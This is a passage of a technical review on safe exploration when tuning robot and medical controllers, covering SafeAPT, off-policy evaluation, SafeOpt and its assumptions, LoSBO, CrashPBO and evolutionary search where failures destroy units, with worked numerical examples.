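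If κ is 2 and the model is right, each shot has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of breaking the threshold. Over 15 independent shots, the chance of at least one violation can reach 29 per cent, so the operator should choose κ with the length of the search in mind. The operator should also decide in advance to stop if no policy passes, because every ESI is then zero and can't be used to rank the policies.

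Kaushik and colleagues compared SafeAPT with three weaker versions. The table shows the average number of violations per search. Each simulated search had 20 attempts, and each real one had 15. In the simulated tasks, a simulator with hidden settings stood in for the real world.

| Version | Landing on an asteroid | Reaching with an arm | Simulated hockey | Real hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
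| Simulated safety scores never corrected | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| Archive built under one set of conditions | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| No archive | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.72 |

In the second row, nearly 16 of 20 simulated hockey shots were unsafe when the search relied on safety scores alone, even though each score was already the worst over several values of friction. The version without an archive broke the threshold less than once per search on the real table, but it was much worse at the task, reaching an average reward of 0.43 out of 1 before its first violation, compared with 0.97 for SafeAPT.

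SafeAPT had no violations on the real table in eight searches, or 120 shots. If the shots were independent, the rule of three would put the violation rate below 2.5 per cent of shots. But shots in the same search share an archive and a model, so they may not be independent. Counted by search, the results are compatible with violations in as many as 31 per cent of searches.

### Damaged robots and learned simulators

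The multiplying rule is a general method for constrained optimization. In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016), Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues used it to help a damaged humanoid robot find a new way to crawl when the simulator is badly wrong. The robot, an iCub, costs around 250,000 euros, so they tested their method, safety-aware Intelligent Trial and Error, on a simulated one. MAP-Elites first built an archive of about 1,500 ways for the intact robot to crawl. The search then had 30 attempts with a damaged robot, and an attempt was unsafe if the contact forces were too high.

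When the search did not account for safety, a median of about 29 of the 30 attempts were unsafe. Treating low force as a second objective alongside speed still left more than 22 unsafe. The multiplying rule reduced the median to below 10 for three kinds of damage and to 14 for the fourth. This is a large improvement, but ten unsafe attempts would still be too many with the real robot.

An operator without a simulator can try to learn one from the machine's own data. In *Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022), the program tries many plans in a learned model before every action. It picks the plan with the least predicted time in unsafe states, using predicted reward to break ties, then carries out the first action and plans again. In two of the three versions, an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites evolves the plans as small neural networks. In one test, on a simulated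 double pendulum, the reward increased with the height of the tip, but anything above a set height counted as unsafe. The pendulum spent 1.1 to 1.4 per cent of the time in the unsafe zone with this method, compared with about 25 per cent with planners that ignored safety.

The learned model needs data before it can screen anything, and here the first episode consisted of random actions. The pendulum spent more of its time in the unsafe zone early in training, between 1.9 and 3.8 per cent. On a real machine it would be better to collect the first data with a safe seed, though the model would then be least accurate for behaviour missing from that data. Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model could easily lead the system into unsafe states.

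### Checking one policy over many scenarios

Another approach is to finish the search in simulation and then check the best policy thoroughly. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) does this with an evolution strategy, which first improves a policy on a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The program then tests the policy on new random scenarios. If the policy fails any of them, the program adds them to the training set and resumes the search. The loop ends when a policy completes a full check without a failure or the computing budget runs out.

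If a policy passes, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that it breaks a safety constraint or misses its promised score in at most a share ε of scenarios. If both δ and ε are 1 per cent, a single fixed test needs 459 scenarios without a failure, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is about 1 per cent. The policies in this study had to pass well over 1,000 in a row. Researchers more commonly report an average over five to ten random seeds, which can hide failures. When Curcio and colleagues checked 25 ready-made reinforcement learning policies for simulated walking robots, 19 failed on safety alone.

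*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) used the method to train very small neural networks to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Some networks controlled the machine directly, and others only added corrections to a conventional controller. The correcting networks looked better in simulation, where all ten quadrotor networks of this kind passed the check, compared with seven of the ten direct ones.

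The best networks of each kind then flew a real quadrotor around an indoor cage. The direct networks completed the course, but the correcting ones crashed at both control rates tested, 50 and 100 times per second. If the real flights had failed as rarely as the simulated ones, at most 1 per cent of the time, the chance of two crashes would have been at most one in 10,000. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the conventional controller, which relied on an approximate model of the drone and worked poorly when the real drone differed from it.

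The range of scenarios in the check matters too. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, widened the range of starting states in stages and repeated the check at each stage. Among the policies that passed the first stage, one could not balance a pole in later tests, and neither of the two quadrotor policies finished its course in a more detailed simulator. The final policies passed the check over a region of starting states 6 times as large for the pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. They worked on the real machines, even with a powerful fan blowing at them.

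A pass in simulation covers only the simulated conditions and the harms that someone wrote down as constraints. A policy may also pass with a failure rate that is too high. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of runs has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 runs.

The check covers only one fixed policy, which is its biggest limitation for an evolutionary search. Cao and colleagues point out that even compressing the network afterwards invalidates the guarantee. The offspring of a verified parent have no guarantee, so if evolution continues on the real machine, every new candidate needs its own check.

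### Estimating results from logged data

Companies and hospitals often have no good simulator but have long records of what an earlier policy did and what happened next. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Its basic tool is importance weighting, which gives more weight to the records in which the old policy acted as the new one would.

Suppose that when a delivery robot meets a pedestrian, it stops 80 per cent of the time and steers around them 20 per cent of the time, at random. The log contains 1,000 meetings. The robot stopped in 800 of them, with 8 near misses, and steered around the person in 200, with 6 near misses. A new candidate would steer around people 80 per cent of the time. Each record's weight is the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability:

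- stopping: 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25
- steering around: 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

The candidate's estimated near-miss rate is (8 × 0.25 + 6 × 4) / 1,000, or 2.6 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for the old policy, so the operator can reject the candidate without running it.

However, almost all of that estimate comes from six near misses, and one more would have raised it by 0.4 percentage points. This problem gets much worse when a run contains several decisions, because the weights multiply. A run with ten meetings in which the robot steered around the person every time would get a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million, and could outweigh all the other runs in the log. *CoinDICE* (2020) identifies the resulting variance as the main difficulty with such methods.

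A standard approximation divides the number of logged runs by the average squared weight, which gives the number of runs of the candidate itself that would be equally informative. For 1,000 logged runs, the results are:

| How often the candidate steers around people | One meeting per run | Ten meetings per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 941 | 545 |
| 50% | 640 | 12 |
| 80% | 308 | less than 1 |

Logged data can screen candidates that differ slightly from the old policy, but the data are nearly useless for candidates that differ greatly. Two methods partly remedy this. Dividing by the sum of the weights can greatly reduce the variance but introduces some bias, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Estimates from a model fitted to predict the results also usually vary less, but they are biased if the model is inaccurate.

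Many evolutionary candidates always take the same action in the same situation. If the old policy did too, the log contains nothing about the actions it never took. The usual estimate counts this missing evidence as zero, which is cautious when estimating rewards but dangerous when counting harm events. It is safer to score each harmless run as 1 and each harmful run as 0, then estimate the average, so that missing evidence counts against the candidate.

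Logged data are more useful for screening candidates on websites than on most robots, because a website can easily choose pages at random and record the probability of each choice. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes using estimates from logged data to give a business manager some guarantee about a recommendation system before its launch.

### Refusing a candidate

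*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that screens a policy by computing a lower confidence limit on its average result. The user chooses a baseline and an acceptable error rate, δ, and the algorithm searches for a promising policy. If the policy's lower limit is below the baseline, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the operator keeps the old policy.

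For example, suppose the old robot policy avoids near misses in 98.6 per cent of meetings, and a candidate's estimated rate is 99.0 per cent with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The candidate's 95 per cent lower limit is about 98.2 per cent, which is below the old policy's rate, so the algorithm rejects it despite its higher estimate. With about six times as much data, the standard error would fall to 0.2 percentage points, and a candidate with the same estimate would pass.

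Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the limit. One makes no assumption about the shape of the data. The other two, a t-test and a resampling method called the bootstrap, need less data but rely on assumptions that are often slightly false. In a test with skewed data and a permitted error rate of 5 per cent, the assumption-free limit was never wrong in 100,000 repetitions, and the bootstrap was wrong about 5 per cent of the time, as intended. The assumption-free limit rejects more candidates, but that seems justified when a bad one could injure someone.

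All three also assume that the future resembles the past, which may fail if, for instance, the robots move to a busier street. They limit only the average result, but *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) argues that in high-risk uses the spread of results can be just as important, since a good average may include a few disasters.

### Scoring the estimators

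Companies often use these estimates to make a shortlist for live A/B tests, and the wrong kind of error can fill the shortlist with harmful policies. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, give an example with two estimators that score the same on three standard measures of accuracy. One underrates some good policies, while the other overrates some bad ones and puts them among its top three. Their alternative measure, SharpeRatio@k, borrows from finance:

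SharpeRatio@k = (best@k − baseline) / std@k

Here best@k is the true value of the best policy among the estimator's top k, the baseline is the value of the old policy, and std@k is the standard deviation of the true values in the top k. If the old policy has a value of 5, an estimator that shortlists policies with values of 8, 7 and 6 scores 3.7. An estimator that shortlists policies with values of 8, 7 and 1 scores only 1.0, although its best policy is equally good.

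Kiyohara and colleagues compared five common estimators ten times on each of seven simulated tasks. The best estimator according to SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best according to the older measures in 36, 42 and 59 of the 70 cases, depending on the measure. An operator who chooses an estimator only for its accuracy may therefore test worse policies on real users.

The ratio is still an odd measure of safety, because it penalizes unusually good policies as well as bad ones. A shortlist worth 12, 6 and 6 scores only 2.5, though every policy on it beats the old one. When harm is the main concern, counting how many of the top k policies fall below the safety threshold would be more direct. Both measures require the policies' true values, so an operator can use them to choose an estimator on simulated or past problems but not to judge a new candidate.

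### Classifiers and human reviewers

A classifier can learn from labelled examples to block candidates that look dangerous. A person can also do this by inspecting a candidate's settings or watching it in simulation, and is better able to notice a danger that nobody defined in advance. People can understand the four settings of an exoskeleton's control law, but not the thousands of weights in a neural network.

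In the earlier example of 200 candidates, each with a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the unsafe ones reduces the chance of running at least one from 98 per cent to 33 per cent. If the reviewer also blocks 10 per cent of the safe candidates, only about one in six blocked candidates is unsafe, and engineers may start to overrule the reviewer.

If the safety budget allows no unsafe runs, the screen must be much better. To be 95 per cent confident that no unsafe candidate runs, the reviewer could miss at most about 1.3 per cent of the unsafe candidates. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would require the reviewer to catch every one of about 230 known unsafe candidates. Few operators have that many examples. Kaushik and colleagues note that a system that learns to judge safety while it runs may break the safety constraints in the process.

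Adding a second screen helps if the two make different mistakes. Two independent screens that each miss 10 per cent of unsafe candidates together miss 1 per cent, which lowers the chance of running an unsafe one to about 4 per cent. But if a simulator's floor is unrealistically dry, a reviewer who watches its videos won't see the skids it fails to reproduce. In an evolutionary method, one miss can lead to more, because the offspring of an unsafe candidate that passes will probably pass too.

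### The best of many estimates

Every screen becomes less reliable when the operator uses it to choose the best candidate. Suppose a brace must keep the wearer's toe at least 10 millimetres from the floor, and 200 candidates all have a true clearance of 9 millimetres. The operator estimates each clearance from logged data with a standard error of 1 millimetre. About 32 of these unsafe candidates will appear to pass, and the one whose clearance is most overestimated will look comfortably safe, at about 11.7 millimetres.

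Real candidates differ, so the winner is usually better than average, but by less than it seems. If the true differences are about as large as the errors, roughly half of the winner's apparent lead over the average is luck. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) chooses the candidate with the highest lower limit instead of the highest estimate, which penalizes candidates with little evidence. This helps when some estimates are much noisier than others, but it chooses the same winner when all are equally noisy, as with the brace.

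The more general solution is to test the winner on data that wasn't used to choose it. A fresh estimate for the brace would average 9 millimetres. If that estimate had to exceed the threshold by 1.645 standard errors, the unsafe winner would have a 0.4 per cent chance of passing. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of their data to find one promising policy and the rest for a single safety test. They explain that testing two policies on the same data, and accepting either if it passes, can double the error rate.

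Repeating the whole procedure can raise the chance of accepting a bad policy. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the 2015 paper's limit on this chance over k rounds from 2δ to k × δ, where δ is the error rate for each round. An operator who tests one candidate in each of ten generations at a 5 per cent error rate could face a 50 per cent chance of accepting a bad one. Keeping the total at 5 per cent would require an error rate of 0.5 per cent for each test.

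Held-out data also become a less independent test once their results influence which parents survive, because later generations partly adapt to them, so the next test needs new records. A simulator can produce new scenarios for every test, but dividing a log of 4,000 runs among ten generations leaves only 400 for each, which makes standard errors about three times as large as with the full log. It therefore makes sense to use the search data for routine screening and save the held-out records for candidates about to run on real equipment or people.

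## Predicting which untested candidates are safe

Once a few candidates have run safely on the real equipment, the operator has to decide which untested ones may run next. Past results can guide that decision only if one candidate's safety is related to another's.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose 50 candidates have all run safely and a method recommends a 51st. The results fit equally well with the new candidate being safe or with it throwing its wearer to the floor. The method receives the same data in both cases, so it makes the same recommendation, and in the second case the wearer gets hurt.

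This argument applies to any method, no matter how many runs it has completed. Only a method that never tries anything new is safe in every possible situation. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) likewise concludes that no algorithm can succeed without additional assumptions. Without them, safe seeds give the search a starting point but don't justify trying any other candidate.

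The operator therefore needs an assumption that rules out the bad situation, and any promise of safety is only as good as that assumption.

### The Lipschitz rule

The simplest assumption is an upper limit on how fast the safety score can change as a candidate's settings change. This limit is the Lipschitz constant, L. For any two candidates x and x′ that are a distance d apart:

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · d

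If x has scored s(x), the worst possible score for x′ is s(x) − L · d. The untested candidate is therefore certain to meet the threshold h if

d ≤ (s(x) − h) / L

With a score of 5, a threshold of 2 and a constant of 3, every candidate within a distance of 1 is safe. Each new safe result adds a similar zone around it, so the safe region (the untested candidates judged safe so far) can grow step by step.

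If the true constant is 6, a candidate at distance 0.8 would pass the check but could score as low as 5 − 6 × 0.8 = 0.2. The correct safe distance would be 0.5. With four settings, halving the radius of a zone reduces its volume to a sixteenth, so the guarantee would not hold in about 94 per cent of the zone the operator approved.

The rule works well for the delivery robot, which stops 9.75 centimetres short of a person when it travels at 1.9 metres per second. At speeds up to 2 metres per second, each extra 0.1 metres per second adds at most 10 centimetres to the stopping distance. The rule therefore allows an increase of 0.0975 metres per second, or 5.1 per cent, which is close to the true limit of 5.3 per cent. Here the constant comes from the equation for stopping distance, so the operator has good reason to trust it.

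The constant L is much harder to estimate from the search's own results. The steepest change seen so far gives only a lower bound on L, because there may be a steeper drop between untested candidates. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reject such estimates where safety is a strict requirement, because the runs needed to make them would themselves have to be safe.

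Some safety scores have no Lipschitz constant. If a walker scores 1 for staying upright and 0 for falling, a tiny change in the settings can switch the score from 1 to 0. A score that changes gradually, such as the smallest distance between toe and floor, suits the rule better.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process, the kind of model that SafeAPT uses to predict safety scores, starts from what the operator believes before any runs. Suppose the operator expects a typical candidate to score 2, with a standard deviation of 2. The operator also chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the scores of two candidates are related. A common one gives them the correlation

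ρ = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the candidates and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which scores stay similar. If one candidate then scores 5, and the measurement is exact, the model predicts the following for a candidate at distance d:

- predicted score: 2 + ρ × (5 − 2)
- standard deviation: 2 × √(1 − ρ²)

With a length scale of 1, this gives:

| Distance from the tested candidate | Correlation | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations |
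|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.67 | 0.80 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 2.4 | 2.0 | −1.6 |

The model predicts a similar score with little uncertainty close to the tested candidate, and returns to the operator's initial belief far from it. If the operator requires the last column to be at least 2, the safe region extends to a distance of 0.67. Doubling the length scale doubles that distance. The length scale therefore plays much the same role as the Lipschitz constant, and setting it too long is as dangerous as setting the constant too small.

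With several results, the model combines them all. If the starting expectation is zero, the formulas are:

μ(x) = kᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k

As before, μ is the predicted score and σ is its standard deviation. The list y contains the measured scores, k contains the covariances (correlations scaled by the spread of the scores) between the new candidate and the tested ones, and K contains the covariances among the tested candidates. The term k(x, x) is the variance of the new candidate's score before any runs, and I is the identity matrix. The variance of the measurement noise is v, and including it keeps the model from fitting every measured score exactly.

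Bayesian optimization is a search that uses such a model to choose each new candidate. It usually picks one candidate at a time, whereas an evolutionary search maintains a population.

### One round of SafeOpt

The best-known safe version is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It combines a Gaussian process with the Lipschitz rule. The model gives each candidate a range for its true score, from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β sets the degree of caution, as κ does in SafeAPT. The ranges can only shrink as results come in. In the original version, a single score measures both performance and safety.

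The invented example below has six candidates that differ in one setting. The threshold is 2 and the Lipschitz constant is 3. Before this round, the safe region contained B, C and D.

| Candidate | Setting | Range for the score | Safe? | Could be the best? | Could enlarge the safe region? | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.9 to 5.4 | no | – | – | – |
| B | 0.5 | 2.8 to 4.2 | yes | no | yes | 1.4 |
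| C | 1.0 | 4.2 to 4.8 | yes | yes | no | 0.6 |
| D | 1.5 | 4.3 to 5.3 | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| E | 2.0 | 2.9 to 6.1 | yes | yes | yes | 3.2 |
| F | 2.5 | 0.4 to 7.2 | no | – | – | – |

1. SafeOpt updates the safe region. It takes the lower limit of each candidate already inside and subtracts the largest possible drop on the way to a new one. From D to E this gives 4.3 − 3 × 0.5 = 2.8, so E joins. The best such figure for A or F is 1.3, so they stay out.
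2. It finds the safe candidates that could be the best. D scores at least 4.3, so any candidate whose upper limit is below 4.3 is out of the running. This eliminates B.
3. It finds the safe candidates that could enlarge the region. If B scored its upper limit of 4.2, then A would be certain to score at least 2.7. B is therefore worth considering even though it can't be the best.
4. From all the candidates found in steps 2 and 3, it runs the one with the widest range, which is E.

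If the run narrows E's range to 3.6–4.4, F is certain to score at least 2.1 and joins the safe region in the next round. If the run narrows E's range to 2.9–3.3, F stays out for now.

SafeOpt uses optimistic upper limits to decide what is worth learning but only lower limits to decide what is safe. It can reach only candidates connected to the safe seeds by a chain of safe steps, so it will not find an excellent policy cut off from them by an unsafe area.

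Later versions model several safety functions separately. A version popular in robotics drops the Lipschitz constant and relies only on the model's lower limits, so its safety depends even more on the choice of β and the length scale.

### Spinal cord patients and quadrotors

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes StageOpt, which first enlarges the safe region and then looks for the best candidate inside it. The researchers used it to choose patterns of electrical stimulation for tetraplegic patients, who have lost movement in all four limbs. A bad pattern is often painful and can set back rehabilitation. The algorithm chose which electrodes to use, and the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths. The physicians were confident that the search had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations.

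*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) reports a similar search, using a newer algorithm called HdSafeBO, for stimulation settings that activate some muscles without activating others. The first 132 stimulations used settings already common in therapy. The algorithm then recommended 441 of the next 504, and a therapist chose the other 63. Each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds.

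In that experiment, therapists supervised all the stimulations, and the researchers allowed only electrode arrangements consistent with clinical experience. These precautions make it hard to say how much of the safety came from the algorithm. They are still worth using in other searches on people, since neither depends on the Gaussian process being right.

The quadrotor experiments put equipment at risk rather than patients. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization to tune real machines. Sixteen used safe exploration, three of them to tune quadrotors. One of these three allowed for changes in the aircraft's behaviour over time. The other two set β to 2, which is common but a serious weakness.

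### What the guarantee requires

SafeOpt comes with a mathematical proof that, with high probability, it never runs an unsafe candidate. According to Fiedler and colleagues, the proof requires the following:

- at least one safe seed
- a correct upper limit on the Lipschitz constant
- measurement noise whose extremes are no more likely than those of a bell curve of known width
- a safety function of a type that the chosen kernel can represent
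- a known upper limit on the function's norm, which roughly measures how large and how irregular the function is by the standards of that kernel
- a value of β calculated from these quantities

One standard formula for β is

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where B is the limit on the norm, R describes the noise, γ is the most that the runs so far could have revealed about the function, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. This formula often gives a large β. In the earlier example with a single tested candidate, raising β from 2 to 10 would shrink the safe distance from 0.67 to 0.15. A search that cautious may hardly move at all, and Fiedler and colleagues could find no earlier implementation that used a valid formula. Programmers set β to 2, 3 or 4 instead.

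SafeOpt requires limits that are right for all candidates after every run, whatever the true safety function is. Limits of two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of a bell curve's area, but that figure applies to one candidate at one moment, and only if its score came from the bell curve in the model.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the shortcut on 100 random functions, each with a norm of 10, so the formula would have made β greater than 10. They generated 10,000 sets of noisy data for each function, fitted a Gaussian process to each set and used a β of 2. On average, the true function went outside the limits at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the shortcut failed much more often for some functions than for others.

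They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, starting from random safe seeds, and 2,862 of the searches tried at least one unsafe candidate. The Lipschitz constant was correct, with a margin of 10 per cent, and the kernel suited the function, so most real searches would start with less knowledge. A different function would give a different failure rate, but the experiment shows that a proof for SafeOpt does not cover a program that uses a β of 2.

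Fiedler and colleagues also built a version that uses a valid, less cautious formula for β, and it stayed safe in their tests. It still needs a limit on the norm, and setting that limit too low again led to many violations. They know of no way to derive such a limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer can work out how much farther a robot travels before stopping if it goes slightly faster, but the norm has no comparable physical meaning.

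### Relying on the Lipschitz constant alone

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), bases safety on two quantities: the Lipschitz constant and the largest possible measurement error, E. If a tested candidate has a measured score of y, an untested one at distance d is safe when

y − E − L · d ≥ h

With a measured score of 5, a maximum error of 0.5, a constant of 3 and a threshold of 2, the safe distance is 0.83 instead of 1. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose which of the safe candidates to run. A poor model may waste runs, but it can't make an unsafe candidate look safe. The operator can therefore adjust β freely to make the search more efficient.

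The safety rule doesn't depend on how the search proposes candidates, so it could also screen the random offspring of an evolutionary search. The operator would reject any offspring too far from every tested candidate.

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO works through a list of candidates, which becomes impractically long as the number of settings grows. With ten values per setting, four settings give 10,000 candidates and ten settings give 10 billion. Fiedler and colleagues describe a variant, LoS-GP-UCB, that doesn't need the list and can handle a moderately large number of settings.

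*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the Lipschitz constant and the largest possible error are usually unknown too, and that estimating the constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. Its own algorithm estimates the norm from the data.

The objection is fair when the only information comes from the search itself. But LoSBO's quantities are easier to reason about, and engineers can sometimes derive the constant from physics or a detailed simulation. This works for a robot's braking distance but probably not for a wearer's reaction to a new pattern of assistance, because no equation predicts that reaction and one stumble can produce a larger error than anyone expected.

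### Replacing one assumption with another

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions behind SafeOpt. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) deals with measurement noise that has occasional extreme errors or that varies from one candidate to another. Before each decision, the method draws many simulated errors from a model of the noise and uses the largest as its limit on the measurement error. It is called scenario programming because each simulated error is one scenario that the limit has to cover.

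The formula requires few simulated errors. With one function to measure and the settings used in the experiments, it gives 71 for the first round and 171 for the 200th. These settings allow up to a 10 per cent chance that a real error exceeds the limit, with 99.9 per cent confidence in the simulated sample. Where the harm is injury, an operator would want a much smaller chance.

In one test, the typical error was a fifth of the setting's value, and errors were occasionally larger. The older limits led to an unsafe run and the new ones did not. However, the older method was given a noise level of only 0.00001, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of badly underestimating the noise. The new method also tuned two settings of a simulated robot arm for 200 iterations without a violation. It still assumes a known norm, which the experiments set to 1.

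The next algorithm, from *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), removed that requirement. It generates whole random functions from a model that the operator chooses, then adjusts each one to fit the results so far. Their highest and lowest values at each candidate become the limits. If the true safety function is like one more draw from the same model, it will probably lie within these limits. A simple example with 1,000 candidates required 21,338 random functions, but a more efficient version of the method needed only 674 in its final step.

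In a test on a real Furuta pendulum, the search tuned two settings of a controller that balances a rod upright at the end of a rotating arm. A run counted as safe if the arm stayed within 90 degrees of its central position and the rod within 45 degrees of upright. Starting from one pair of settings known to be safe, the search completed 20 iterations without an unsafe run, and the rod wobbled much less with the final settings.

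Twenty clean runs are weak evidence by themselves, since they are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 14 per cent per run. The mathematical guarantee adds little for a whole search because it applies to each iteration separately and allows a 10 per cent chance of failure each time. If each iteration failed independently with that probability, the chance of at least one failure in 20 iterations would be 88 per cent.

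The method also assumes that the operator has chosen a suitable model, and Tokmak and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong choice for future work. As the impossibility argument implies, they could remove the norm assumption only by replacing it with another. In practice, the operator has to decide which assumption they can best defend for their machine.

### Where practice stands

Practice lags behind theory. In a September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues, 57 of the 110 studies used plain Bayesian optimization, with no special treatment of safety. Most hardware studies with safe exploration still fix β and the Gaussian process settings in advance, and according to the review, it isn't always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function. A study of autonomous racing reported safety violations caused by wrong settings. Stenger and colleagues think that fixed values can still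 produce usefully cautious behaviour, which seems reasonable as long as nobody presents it as a guarantee.

None of the review's 17 medical studies, which include work on exoskeletons and artificial legs, is among the 16 that use safe exploration, so someone planning a search on exoskeleton wearers will find few examples to copy. Medical researchers may be relying on narrow ranges of settings and close supervision instead.

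The number of settings also limits these methods. The vast majority of the hardware studies tuned fewer than ten. Studies of Bayesian optimization with many settings often tune more than 100, but in simulation. Computing time also grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes each model update take about eight times as long. These methods suit a control law with four settings but can't directly handle a neural network with thousands of weights.

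For a small problem, an operator should consider whether an evolutionary search is necessary at all. Stenger and colleagues cite several benchmarks in which ordinary Bayesian optimization needed fewer runs than other general-purpose methods, and fewer runs usually mean less exposure. (The next section covers a direct comparison of SafeOpt with evolutionary methods, including a safe form of CMA-ES.)

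### Learning from crashes

If a failure takes only a few minutes and a spare propeller to fix, SafeOpt may be too cautious. Fiedler and colleagues recommend methods that allow some crashes in such cases, because riskier exploration can lead to a better final policy.

Often the only information the search gets from a failed run is that it failed. The simplest approach gives every crashed candidate the same bad score, but the resulting sudden drop in scores can make a Gaussian process, which assumes smooth changes, less accurate. Other methods train a classifier to predict which settings are likely to cause a crash, or insert made-up pessimistic scores where crashes occurred.

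Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, developed a version for tasks that people find easier to judge than to measure. In their method, CrashPBO, a person reports which of two runs was better and whether either one crashed. The method then records every crashed candidate as worse than every successful one, so 4 crashes and 16 successes, for example, give the model 64 extra comparisons to steer it away from the settings that failed.

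In tests on artificial functions where about half of all candidates would crash, 11 per cent of the runs crashed with this method, compared with 30 per cent for the same search without crash reports. The final policies were also slightly better. This 63 per cent reduction in crashes applies when each new candidate is compared with the best one so far. When both candidates in a comparison were new, crashes fell by only a third, from 18 to 12 per cent.

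Menn and colleagues also tested SafeOpt, with β set to 2. When its model had the correct settings, it crashed rarely but found policies no better than those from random search. On standard test functions that did not match its model, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO and sometimes got stuck near its starting point. An operator who guesses SafeOpt's settings may therefore end up with worse policies and little added safety.

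On real machines the crash counts were:

| Task | Settings tuned | Crashes or failures with CrashPBO | Same method without crash reports | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter backflips | 2 | 2 or 3 in 15 for each of three people | – | – |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 3 | 4 in 20 | 8 in 20 | 9 in 20 |
| Swinging up a pendulum with added weight | 3 | 6 in 20 | 8 in 20 | 12 in 20 |
| Steering a one-wheeled robot in a figure of eight | 4 | 4 in 20 | – | – |
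| Driving the same robot over a ramp | 4 | 3 in 20 | – | – |

The pendulum results suggest that crash reports help, but the numbers are small. If crash reports made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 4 against 8 about 30 per cent of the time. The counts for the one-wheeled robot also include behaviour the user merely disliked, such as turning too slowly on the ramp. For the quadcopter, the median crashed run took 75 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for a successful one, so avoiding crashes saved time as well as reducing wear.

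At these crash rates, mostly between 13 and 30 per cent, a safety budget of three would run out within 10 to 23 runs on average. Menn and colleagues define a crash as unwanted behaviour from which the system can recover, perhaps after a reset. That could include a stumble caught by a harness, if the wearer had agreed to the risk, but not a fall on the stairs. For cases in between, Stenger and colleagues point to methods that allow a fixed number of failures during the search. These methods fit a small safety budget better than SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid all failures, or CrashPBO, which sets no limit on their number.

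## Keeping an evolutionary search among safe candidates

An operator who wants to keep a whole population instead of switching to Bayesian optimization can limit how widely the evolutionary search explores. Another option is to add a rule that rejects riskier candidates or moves them closer to ones that have already run safely.

### When every failure destroys a unit

Doctors can look inside the gut with a robotic capsule that the patient swallows. Suppose engineers have 30 prototypes for animal tests and evolve the control software by radioing a new version to each capsule. Some versions will be lethal, meaning they wreck the capsule they run on. Wrecked capsules can't be replaced, so each loss makes every later generation one candidate smaller. Allmendinger and Knowles (2011), in *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments*, studied how to set up an evolutionary search for this situation.

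The experiments used artificial problems with 50 yes-or-no settings, and one score measured both performance and safety. For each problem, the search started from the best 30 of 1,000 random candidates, and the lethal threshold was the score of the 250th best. About three-quarters of random candidates would therefore have destroyed a unit, but the starting population scored well above the threshold. Each search could last 200 generations, and the results are averages over 100 repetitions.

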